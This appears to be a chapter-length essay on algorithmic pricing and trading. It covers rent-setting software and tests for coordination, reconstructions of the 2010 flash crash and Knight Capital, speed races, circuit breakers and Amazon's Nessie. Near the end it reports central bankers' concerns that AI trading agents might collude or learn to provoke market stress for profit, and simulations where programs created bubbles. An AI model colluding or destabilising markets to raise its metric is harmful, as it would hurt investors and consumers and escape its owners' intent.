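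Online sellers commonly use repricers, fixed rules that calculate a seller's price from a rival's. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022) examined the repricers used by Amazon sellers. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) reports that Musolff, like Brown and MacKay, found that repricers can raise prices, although they typically cannot learn.

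Suppose two sellers of the same kettle each use a rule that undercuts the other by a cent, down to a minimum of $20. The price soon falls to $20 and stays there. If one seller adds an instruction to jump to $30 whenever the price reaches the minimum, the other's rule follows it up to $29.99 and the undercutting starts again. The average price is now about $25. This is another Edgeworth cycle, like those in Klein's simulations and Overture's auctions, except that here a person wrote the instruction that raised prices.

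### Rents in downturns and recoveries

Calder-Wang and Kim studied software that recommends rents to the managers of large apartment buildings. The main products were RealPage's YieldStar and a competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017. Managers reportedly accept 80–90% of YieldStar's recommendations. The researchers identified each product's users from conference surveys, vendors' press releases and social media. They combined this with yearly asking rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings, and those that used the software contained about a third of the flats.

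Calder-Wang and Kim consider two ways the software could affect rents. It could help a landlord react faster to changes in demand, or it could set rents that maximize its users' combined profit. They call the second possibility coordination, without implying that anyone agreed to it. The two possibilities lead to different patterns.

| Comparison | Faster reactions, downturn | Faster reactions, recovery | Coordination |
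|---|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in the same market | Users have lower rents and higher occupancy | Users have higher rents and lower occupancy | Users have higher rents and lower occupancy |
| Users with more neighbours on the software | Rents and occupancy both fall | Rents and occupancy both rise | Rents rise and occupancy falls |

A downturn is the best time to check whether landlords who use pricing software react faster than those who don't. In 2009, landlords using the software asked for about 3.7% less rent than non-users for buildings of similar quality in the same area. From 2014 to 2016, their rents were about 2–3% higher than non-users' and their occupancy was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points lower. Users also cut rents more in areas where unemployment rose more. This is good evidence that the software tracked a noisy market faster than landlords did without it.

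The data are weaker evidence that the software earned its users more money during the downturn. In 2009, users' occupancy was only about 0.4 percentage points higher than non-users', a difference that is not statistically significant in the researchers' preferred analysis. If landlords had let every occupied flat at the asking rent, users would have taken in about 3% less than non-users in 2009 and about 2% more in 2015. The actual gap in 2009 was probably smaller, because many tenants were still paying rents set in earlier years and the calculation leaves out the costs of empty flats.

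In a separate calculation, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords without the software set markups about 49% too high to maximize their own profit in 2009–2011 and about 29% too low in 2016–2019. If that is right, software had a lot of room to improve on human pricing, contrary to the view that people are already close to the limit in messy tasks. Unlike the comparison of rents, these estimates depend heavily on the researchers' model of the market.

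The second row of the table can help detect coordination. If landlords are not coordinating, those without the software keep their rents too high when demand falls, and some of their tenants move to buildings that use it. As more landlords adopt the software, fewer tenants are left to attract this way, so users' rents and occupancy both fall. In a recovery, both rise. If landlords are coordinating, a larger group of users can instead push rents up and accept more empty flats.

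The data fit coordination better. When YieldStar's share of a neighbourhood's flats rose by 50 percentage points, rents in buildings that already used it rose by about 2% and occupancy fell by 2 points. For the same increase in LRO's share, rents rose by about 3.6% and occupancy fell by 2.8 points. The competing product's share had no significant effect in these small neighbourhoods. Calder-Wang and Kim do not treat this as proof, because higher costs in the same places could also raise rents and reduce occupancy.

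### Testing whose profit the rents maximize

To deal with the problem of costs, the researchers first estimated how tenants in ten cities respond to rents. A building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 3.3% of its demand, but if all the buildings in the data do so together, they lose only about 1.3%, because tenants have fewer places to go. Landlords who act together can therefore charge a larger markup over cost.

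In the simplest case, the markup that maximizes profit is the rent divided by this sensitivity, which economists call the elasticity of demand. With a rent of $1,800 and an elasticity of 3.26, the best markup is $552. If the users of one program act together and face an elasticity of 3.12, their best markup is $577, or $25 more. But nobody outside the company knows the landlord's true costs, so a rent of $1,800 could come from a competing landlord with a cost of $1,248 or a coordinating landlord with a cost of $1,223.

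The full test generalizes this calculation. Let $\Pi_f$ be the profit of landlord $f$, and suppose that each landlord who uses the software maximizes

$$\Pi_f+\tau\sum_{g}\Pi_g,$$

where the sum covers the other landlords on the same software. If $\tau=0$, each landlord maximizes only its own profit. If $\tau=1$, they all maximize their joint profit. For any value of $\tau$, the rents imply a set of costs:

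$$\mathbf{c}(\tau)=\mathbf{p}-\boldsymbol{\eta}(\tau),\qquad \boldsymbol{\eta}(\tau)=-\big[H(\tau)\odot\Omega\big]^{-1}\mathbf{D}.$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ lists the rents, $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ the markups and $\mathbf{D}$ the demand for each type of flat. The matrix $\Omega$ gives the effect of each rent on the demand for every flat. The matrix $H(\tau)$ contains 1 for each pair of flats with the same owner, $\tau$ for each pair with different owners who use the same software, and 0 for all other pairs. The symbol $\odot$ means that the two matrices are multiplied entry by entry.

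The test then compares values of $\tau$ by how believable the implied costs are. Suppose a new building with the same software opens next to an old one. A landlord who cared only about its own profit would cut its markup to compete. If the two buildings are coordinating, the old building's rent will fall by less. Someone who assumed competition would then have to attribute the high rent to a rise in the old building's costs, even though those costs had not changed. Under the correct value of $\tau$, such unexplained changes in cost should be unrelated to the number of similar buildings nearby.

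For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same product. Calder-Wang and Kim report test statistics of 2.67 for LRO and 2.93 for RealPage in their text, but 2.21 and 2.82 in their table. All four exceed 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between LRO users and RealPage users. The method assumes nothing about whether landlords without the software price well, so mistakes by those landlords cannot decide the result.

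However, the test only ranks theories, so joint profit could fit better than competition and still describe the market poorly. Competition also fits worse than a small degree of coordination, with $\tau=0.1$, so the evidence that there is some coordination is stronger than the evidence on how much. These results all depend on the estimated elasticities, which have changed between versions. An earlier version estimated them at 4.79 for one building and 1.93 for all buildings, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024).

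The market structure makes coordination through software at least plausible. Ownership of flats in Seattle is dispersed, with a concentration index of 61 on the 10,000-point scale used earlier for advertising agencies. If all the buildings that use one vendor's software are counted as a single seller, the index rises to about 2,800. The US Department of Justice considers a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

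### Why there are two estimates of the cost

In their paper of 18 February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average markup on each flat priced with the software. They put the figure at $53 in their slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference six days later.

The two numbers come from different assumptions about RealPage's purchase of LRO. The paper's results for 2019 include $24.9 if YieldStar's users coordinated among themselves and LRO's users did the same separately, and $53.1 for a hypothetical case in which all of the merged company's customers coordinated together. The slides present $53.1 as the average effect and omit the assumption that all the customers coordinated.

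The $25 figure is the one to use because it is the paper's headline estimate and the evidence supports the assumption behind it. RealPage says neither product had access to the other's database, and rents did not change detectably where the merger should have mattered most. For 2018–2019, the test also could not distinguish competition from full coordination among all the merged company's customers. The slides are slightly newer, but their figure is an estimate of what could have happened if the products had merged completely.

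On an average rent of about $1,798, $25 is 1.4% and $53 is 3.0%. Across the 4.2 million flats that used the software, $25 a month is about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion a year, which does not match its monthly total. Calder-Wang and Kim consider their estimate a lower bound, because other landlords would probably raise their rents too. But they also assume that each product's users coordinate fully, and the true figure would be lower if those users coordinated only partly.

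In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost higher, at $70 a month, or 4% of rent. It used the earlier elasticities and a simpler formula, in which tenants' sensitivity to rent falls steadily as the software's share of flats increases. The formula calculates what coordination would cost if it happened, so the estimate is not independent evidence that it did.

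### Pooled information and nearly full buildings

RealPage's software uses data from many landlords, so better information about demand is another possible explanation for higher rents. Suppose a landlord cannot tell whether demand is weak or strong and charges $1,500 either way. With better data, it charges $1,400 when demand is weak and lets 80 flats, and $1,600 when demand is strong and lets 100. The average tenant now pays about $1,511, even though the landlord considers only its own profit. A researcher who looked only at years of strong demand would find that rents had risen by $100.

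Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a way to separate this "information effect" from a "collusion effect". They work out which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords did not collude but could have any kind of information about the market. If rents were too high to explain this way, landlords would have to be punishing each other for undercutting. The work is preliminary, but it suggests that even a researcher who helped develop the original test does not think joint profit maximization is the only possible explanation for the data.

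Sharing price data can also push prices down. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) studied petrol retailers that had all received detailed, frequent data on each other's prices. After an antitrust settlement, one firm lost access to the data, and this weakened competition and raised margins. They explain that a firm that cannot follow its rivals' prices closely is in effect committed to its own.

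Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, make a similar argument about rents. If landlords know how full other buildings are, they can cut rents whenever a rival has space, and the rival will cut its rents too. Better forecasts should also lower rents, because landlords who are less uncertain about future demand have less reason to keep a flat empty in the hope of finding a tenant who will pay more. Doane and colleagues think the November 2025 settlement between RealPage and the Justice Department could remove this downward pressure on rents, because it restricted the use of recent data.

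Doane and colleagues' other main point is that American apartment buildings are about 94% full. When one landlord raises its rent, its neighbours have little room for the tenants who leave. They therefore put little competitive pressure on it even without coordination, so landlords gain little by coordinating. Doane and colleagues think this explains why the estimated effect is only about 1.5% of rent, when cartels typically overcharge by 10% or more. They also contrast this effect with a 28% rise in German petrol margins, a figure from the early working paper. The supporting theory, in Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol's *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (2026), also predicts that landlords with more flats will fill more of them and charge less.

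The argument about full buildings is a good reason to expect a small effect, which is consistent with what Calder-Wang and Kim found. Their model already allows costs to rise steeply as a building fills up. The prediction that better information lowers rents fits the data less well. During the recovery, buildings that used the software had higher rents and more empty flats than similar buildings without it, whereas Doane and colleagues' account of better forecasts implies the opposite. Two of the critics have worked as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

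### Several ways to reach the same rent

The petrol and rent studies provide fairly good evidence that prices or markups were higher than competition would have produced, at least where many sellers used software. Neither can show what happened inside the software. The rent data are yearly, so they cannot show whether one building's rent cut led another to cut its rent within weeks. The petrol data are detailed enough to show that stations followed each other's price cuts, but a learned punishment and a fixed matching rule can produce the same sequence of prices. Clark and Ershov also could not tell whether the stations in a market had bought the same program.

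Calder-Wang and Kim list several ways software could arrive at joint-profit rents. Learning programs could find them by trial and error, as in the simulations. A program could also ignore competitors and treat each building as a monopoly, much like Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers.

An ordinary statistical mistake could have the same effect. Landlords tend to raise rents when demand is strong, so occupancy falls less than it would if they raised rents while demand was unchanged. A program that didn't account for this would underestimate how much tenants care about rent. In the simplified example above, a program that put the elasticity at 3.12 when it was 3.26, an error of about 4%, would add the same $25 to the markup as coordination did. If the mistake were larger where many neighbours used the same software and their rents moved together, the test for joint profit could not distinguish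 it from coordination.

Finally, someone could have deliberately programmed the software to maximize joint profit. Harrington has argued that a vendor would avoid this, because landlords would be less willing to buy software that overcharges. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that a vendor might find it easier to keep its customers if rents rise as more landlords join. A rent increase would count as an unintended strategy only if nobody designed it, and an investigator would need the program's code or the vendor's internal documents to establish that.

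## Reconstructions of flash crashes and other trading failures

People who investigate market crashes can often get the evidence that the researchers who studied petrol prices and rents lacked. Exchanges record every trade and the accounts on each side of it, and regulators can demand a firm's code and emails. Regulators have used these powers to reconstruct several flash crashes, which are very fast, large price moves that mostly reverse within minutes or hours. They have the fullest records for the American crash of 6 May 2010.

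### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m. on 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used an algorithm programmed to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long the sale took.

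The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length. At first, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought much of what the algorithm sold. Arbitrageurs did too, buying the cheap futures while selling shares or index funds, and their sales spread the fall to the stock market.

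At about 2:41 the high-frequency traders began selling too. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover, while the algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

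The most extreme prices were in individual shares, and some occurred after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms' programs had stopped trading because prices had moved outside their safety limits. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders that nobody had expected to be filled. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

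### How a volume target speeds up a sale

The algorithm used trading volume to estimate how much of its selling the market could absorb. This is usually reasonable, since heavy trading tends to mean many willing buyers, but it fails when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth.

Suppose other business accounts for $W$ contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands $m$ times within the minute. Total volume is then

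$$V_t = W + 0.09\,m\,V_{t-1}.$$

If $m$ is 1, volume settles at about $1.10W$ and the algorithm sells $0.099W$ a minute. If $m$ is 6, volume settles at about $2.17W$ and the algorithm sells $0.196W$ a minute, roughly twice as fast, although nobody new wants to own the contracts. If $m$ is above 11.1, volume and sales keep growing until something interrupts them. The real market was more complicated, but the calculation shows how a fixed rule can accelerate a sale without any fault in the code.

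According to the joint report, the same company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using a combination of traders' decisions and algorithms based on price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes in May 2010.

The algorithm may have met its target perfectly, but the target omitted price, which the fund presumably cared about. The failure is an extremal case of Goodhart's law in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, because volume stopped being a reliable sign of willing buyers in unusual conditions.

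### Fast traders that kept to their usual pattern

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that traded all day while holding small positions. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. The high-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash.

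Neither group could have absorbed a sale of this size. The high-frequency traders' combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts during the four days, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. While the price was falling, investors who ended the day as large net sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than large net buyers bought.

The researchers then tested whether the high-frequency traders had behaved differently in the crash. They estimated how the group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved on the three earlier days, then checked whether that relationship held as prices fell. They found no significant overall change among the high-frequency traders, but they did find one among the market makers. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change, though it was sensitive enough to detect the market makers' change.

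The high-frequency traders could do harm even while following their usual pattern. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, worth roughly $110 million, and the price fell further. An earlier version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Because prices and holdings affect each other, the final version says only that their sales coincided with further falls. A program that sells whenever it holds too much does little damage when buyers are plentiful, but it can push the price down sharply when they have gone.

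### The dispute over the main cause

Waddell & Reed, the company that made the sale, denied that its trades had been disruptive, according to the trade publication FOW's 2010 report *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, argued in comments to the SEC that its markets had worked properly. It counted 5.7 million of the relevant contracts traded that day, about 1.6 million between 2 and 3 p.m. By that count, the sale was 1.3% of the day's volume and under 5% of that hour's.

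These shares make the sale look smaller than it was, because contracts that traders buy and immediately resell add to volume without relieving the selling pressure. The imbalance of about 34,000 contracts between large sellers and buyers is a better comparison. The algorithm sold about 35,000 during the fall, so without it the two sides would have been nearly equal if everyone else had behaved the same way. They probably would not have, but a sale of that size is hard to dismiss as a minor contributor.

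Kirilenko and colleagues also review several rival explanations. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller had only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the sale's individual orders, found instead that half were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available. They suggest that the usual arbitrage between the futures and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down. Easley and colleagues found signs that trading had become unusually risky for market makers in the hours before the crash. Madhavan found that the index funds that traded at placeholder prices were those whose trading was most scattered across exchanges.

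Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions, and the three explanations are compatible. The large sale helps explain why the futures fell. The limited capacity of the market makers explains why the fall was so steep, and scattered trading helps explain why some shares and funds lost nearly all their value for a few minutes.

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. The CFTC said that his orders contributed to the imbalance on 6 May, but he switched off the program around 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. The only deliberate plan to mislead other traders that investigators found in that day's trading was devised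 by a person.

### Faulty code at Knight Capital

A trading program can do damage because its code is faulty, because it meets conditions its designers did not plan for, or because it and other sound programs amplify one another's actions. The crash of 2010 involved the last two causes. The clearest case of faulty code is the failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012.

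According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight was installing new software on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, and a technician missed one of them. The new software reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had also moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete. So when the market opened, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

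In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It left the firm holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg too. The firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight did not treat them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

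Knight's failure shows how much a simple mistake can harm a firm when software acts faster than people can diagnose it. The SEC's main complaint was that Knight lacked adequate automatic limits on the orders its system could send. We can learn almost nothing from the failure about how well optimizers handle noise, because the faulty server was not optimizing anything.

### Treasuries, sterling and crypto

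On 15 October 2014, the market for US government debt had a similar shock with no large seller behind it. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then went back up. That would have been a large move for a whole day, and no news came out in those minutes to explain it. A 2015 joint staff report by five US agencies found no single cause. Traders had been offering to buy and sell smaller amounts before the move began, and automated trading firms accounted for more than half of the trading. These firms kept trading throughout but offered less at each price.

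The Treasury episode is weaker evidence of programs amplifying one another than the 2010 records, because the agencies could describe how trading changed but could not trace the move to a particular reaction between programs. Kirilenko and colleagues, writing after the episode, suggest that such events may be a feature of automated markets rather than isolated accidents.

Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar early on 7 October 2016, when it was night in London and few people were trading it, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, identified several contributing causes in a January 2017 report. Banks that had sold options on the currency needed to sell more sterling as it fell, and the staff on duty in Asia were less experienced in trading it. The Chicago futures exchange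 then paused trading in sterling futures. The committee thought this may have led some programs to withdraw from the currency market, because they used the futures price to set their own prices there. Those programs could have been working exactly as intended. Stopping was a cautious response to losing a price they depended on, but their combined withdrawal would have left sterling with fewer buyers.

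In the crypto market, amplification comes partly from the exchanges' rules. Many traders borrow to make larger bets and put up some of their own money as security. Someone who puts up $10 to buy $100 of bitcoin loses the whole $10 if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange's software automatically sells the position before then. These forced sales lower the price further and can trigger forced sales of other borrowers' positions.

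After President Trump threatened new tariffs on China on 10 October 2025, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged cryptocurrency positions within about a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Tarun Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025) examines what happened on the exchange Hyperliquid. When forced sales there do not raise enough to cover some traders' losses, the software closes other traders' profitable positions. It closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes, following published rules designed to keep the exchange solvent.

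### What a crash is evidence of

Investigators found no program in any of these cases that had chosen to cause a crash because a crash would raise its metric. The reconstructions therefore do not support citing flash crashes as proof that automated systems are already too clever to control. Many of the programs involved stopped trading, and Knight came close to bankruptcy. Some fast traders may have made money from the swings, but their profits are not evidence that they planned a crash.

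A crash is an unintended strategy in the sense used so far only if causing it raised some system's metric. The volume rule of 2010 is the nearest case, since heavy trading allowed the algorithm to sell faster. But the algorithm could not choose between ways of creating volume, and it would have sold in a rising market too.

These events are better evidence that narrow optimization can do harm without foresight. Each program responded to a few numbers, such as recent volume, its own holdings or a borrower's remaining collateral, and did not account for its effect on everyone else. This fits Barak and Edelman's distinction between powerful short-term systems and long-term planners. But it makes the distinction somewhat less reassuring, because a system that looks ahead only one minute can still disrupt a market worth trillions of dollars.

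### How common very short crashes are

Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argued that crashes happen all the time on a scale too short for people to notice. In American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011, they found 18,520 runs of at least ten consecutive falls, or ten consecutive rises, that moved a price by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. The shortest runs were more frequent than the pattern among longer ones would suggest. The researchers took this as a sign that on timescales below about a second, markets consist of programs reacting to one another without people.

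That is about 14 events per trading day across the market, but less than one a year per share if they were spread evenly over 5,000 shares.

The claim that competing programs caused these events is more doubtful than the count of them. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, found that most of the events they examined began with a type of order that lets a trader buy or sell through many price levels on one exchange without checking for better prices elsewhere. Suppose a fund sells 5,000 shares this way, and buyers want 500 at each of ten prices. The order produces trades at ten successively lower prices in a few thousandths of a second. In the price record, this would look like many programs rushing to sell, though there was only one seller.

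Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders usually traded against extreme price movements in a single share, which dampened them, but tended to add to the pressure when several shares moved sharply at once. So the frequent small events may be mostly harmless and have little in common with the 2010 flash crash, while fast traders can make the rarer, wider ones worse. Johnson and colleagues' data end before regulators introduced most of the present safeguards, so their count is weak evidence of how often such events happen now.

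### Races that last millionths of a second

The same markets provide some of the clearest evidence that optimizers can do very well in noisy conditions. In the three days before the 2010 crash, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the price rose by an average of 0.17 ticks in the second after high-frequency traders had bought more than they sold. A tick, the smallest possible price change, was worth $12.50 per contract, so the average rise was worth about $2 per contract. The traders made 34% of all purchases in which the buyer accepted a seller's posted price, but they made 58% of the last 100 such purchases before a price rise and only 15% just after one.

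A gain of $2, or about 0.17 ticks, would be hard to detect in any one trade. But if prices varied randomly by one tick from second to second, the average gain would reach twice its standard error after about 140 independent trades. As a group, the high-frequency traders made about six trades a second. Noise does little to stop optimizers that get this many attempts from finding small gains.

Much of their advantage probably comes from speed. Suppose the E-mini price jumps in Chicago, and an offer to sell a related fund in New York is still at the old price. Whoever reaches that offer first can buy the fund cheaply, unless the seller cancels in time. Ordinary trading records show only the winner of such a race. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which also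 include the orders and cancellations that arrived too late. The records covered 43 trading days in 2015 and the shares of about 350 large British companies.

For a typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common length was between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, and the average was 79 millionths. Races made up about a fifth of all trading volume. A typical race was worth only about half a tick, or £2, which adds up to roughly £1,100 a day for each share. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and a similar proportion of the losses.

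Aquilina and colleagues estimated that about £60 million a year was at stake in British shares and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year worldwide. The worldwide figure is less certain because it depends on other exchanges resembling London's. They also estimated that eliminating the races would make trading about 17% cheaper for other investors. The cost is easy to overlook because it is only about £42 per £1 million of shares traded.

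This counts strongly against the claim that a messy environment leaves little room for a strong optimizer. Prices a minute ahead are nearly unpredictable, yet these firms earn reliable profits by acting on the tiny part that is predictable. Their trading is also a contest of the kind Grace describes, where a small lead over rivals pays well. The firms' engineers do part of the optimizing by buying faster connections and shortening the code. None of this requires forecasting more than a few seconds ahead, so it doesn't show whether planning over months or years is useful.

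### What circuit breakers have changed

The five-second pause in 2010 is the strongest example in favor of circuit breakers, rules that halt or limit trading after a large price move. The exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini because automatic sell orders set to trigger at lower prices would have pushed it down by more than 6 index points. Traders could still submit and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. The price stopped falling almost at once, although it is not certain that the pause was the reason.

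Individual American shares had no such protection at the time. Regulators introduced pauses for single shares within weeks of the crash and later banned the placeholder quotes that had produced trades at a cent. In 2013 they began replacing the pauses with price bands. Shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the market for a share stays stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole stock market to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. The 7% threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, during the panic over Covid-19.

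A repeat of the one-cent trades is now much less likely, but halts can cause new problems when markets depend on one another. On 24 August 2015, the price bands led to 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to the SEC's staff. Traders could not work out what a fund was worth when many of the shares it held were not trading, so some funds fell much further than their holdings did. The same problem arose in the sterling crash a year later, when the pause in Chicago removed a price that programs elsewhere relied on. Crypto exchanges around the world trade the same coins without a common rule for halts, so a halt on one would leave the others running.

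Circuit breakers also respond to price moves whatever the cause, so they help against faulty code, unfamiliar conditions and amplification if the price moves far enough. They would not stop the speed races, which rarely move a price by more than a tick or two.

### Central banks on trading agents

Most of the programs in these reconstructions followed fairly simple rules. Bank of England officials have been asking what would change if firms gave similar jobs to AI that learns its own rules. Jonathan Hall raised the question in a May speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He is an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank's panel on threats to the financial system. According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), the speech's two main concerns were that deep learning models are complex and unpredictable, and that a model told only to maximize profit might collude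 or destabilize the market.

Hall illustrated these dangers with two examples from AI research. One is an image classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon after a tiny change to the picture. The other is an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal. The selling algorithm of 2010 resembled the paperclip machine on a smaller scale, because its target left out the price.

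The committee later described a more troubling possibility, that models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely (its report is quoted in News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*). Unlike the crashes above, that would be an unintended strategy in the full sense. Programs with a planning module have learned to create bubbles in Dou's simulated market, but no investigation discussed here found a program doing anything similar in a real market.

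Hall was calmer in October 2025, when he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*), though he mentioned herding as a danger to watch. The Bank's warnings became more pointed in June 2026, when Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, devoted a speech to AI and financial stability (*Agents of change*, 2026). She warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they all responded in the same way to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026).

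On 12 November 2026, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). In its assessment that month, the committee also considered many agents at different institutions reacting to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

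The evidence is stronger for some of these dangers than for others. Much simpler programs have already amplified price moves and withdrawn from the market when buyers were scarce, so it is reasonable to expect the same from agents, particularly if many firms build theirs on the same few models. The evidence that trading programs learn to collude comes from simulations. Agents could also be safer than earlier programs in one respect, since a system that understood the news and the state of the market might have noticed in 2010 that it was selling into a collapse. It might then have slowed down or rushed to sell before everyone else, depending on what its owner had asked it to maximize.

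The Bank, the BIS and Germany's central bank are jointly studying herding by AI agents, according to *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. The project also covers circuit breakers and emergency "kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if AI models malfunctioned. The sterling crash suggests that such tests should include how the agents behave when a halt elsewhere removes a price they have learned to rely on.

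## Court records and internal documents on who devised the strategies

The SEC could trace Knight Capital's losses to a single server because it had the firm's records. Lawsuits have uncovered similar records about pricing and advertising software, and a whistleblower released internal documents about Facebook's feed. These documents can sometimes show whether a program found a profitable strategy or people built it in, which the price data did not show.

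The documents are not equally reliable. A complaint presents one side's allegations, and even when it quotes a company's own emails, that side's lawyers chose which ones to quote. An admission is better evidence, since companies rarely concede harmful facts without reason. Court findings made after a trial would be better still, but the main cases here have produced almost none.

### Amazon's price rises

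In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon for illegally protecting a monopoly. Part of their complaint concerns Project Nessie, a pricing program. According to Fortune (2023), the FTC alleges that Amazon used Nessie to predict where other shopping sites would follow a price increase, and kept the higher price when they did. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the FTC also alleges Amazon began testing the program in 2010 to see which retailers tracked its prices.

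Such a program does not need very accurate predictions. Suppose Amazon sells 1,000 pairs of headphones a week at a profit of $3 each, then raises the price by $2. If rivals follow, it sells 950 pairs and earns $4,750 a week instead of $3,000. If they don't, it sells 400 pairs, earns $2,000, and goes back to the old price after a week. A successful rise that lasts ten weeks brings in an extra $17,500, while a failed one costs $1,000, so the attempt is worth making if rivals are more than about 5% likely to follow.

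The plan depends on how other companies react, and Barak and Edelman expect that kind of dependence to defeat elaborate strategies. But this plan requires predicting only the next move, and Amazon can reverse a mistake within days. The FTC says Amazon itself calculated that Nessie generated more than $1 billion in additional profit from 2016 through 2018. In a passage quoted by Publishers Weekly (2023), it also alleges that Amazon switched the program off during periods of outside scrutiny and back on afterwards.

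Amazon says the FTC has mischaracterized Nessie. Its spokesman, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Amazon's 'secret ad pricing scheme' revealed in previously redacted documents*, described the program as an attempt to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. He said it ran on some products for a few years, didn't work as intended, and ended several years ago.

The two accounts could describe much the same mechanism. When two sellers' programs copy each other's prices, one accidental discount can leave both stuck at the low price until someone raises one price and the other program follows. In the earlier kettle example, the person who told a repricer to jump from $20 to $30 was solving the same problem. The dispute is over whether Amazon was restoring ordinary prices or pushing them above the competitive level. The $1 billion figure does not settle this without a benchmark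 for what prices would otherwise have been.

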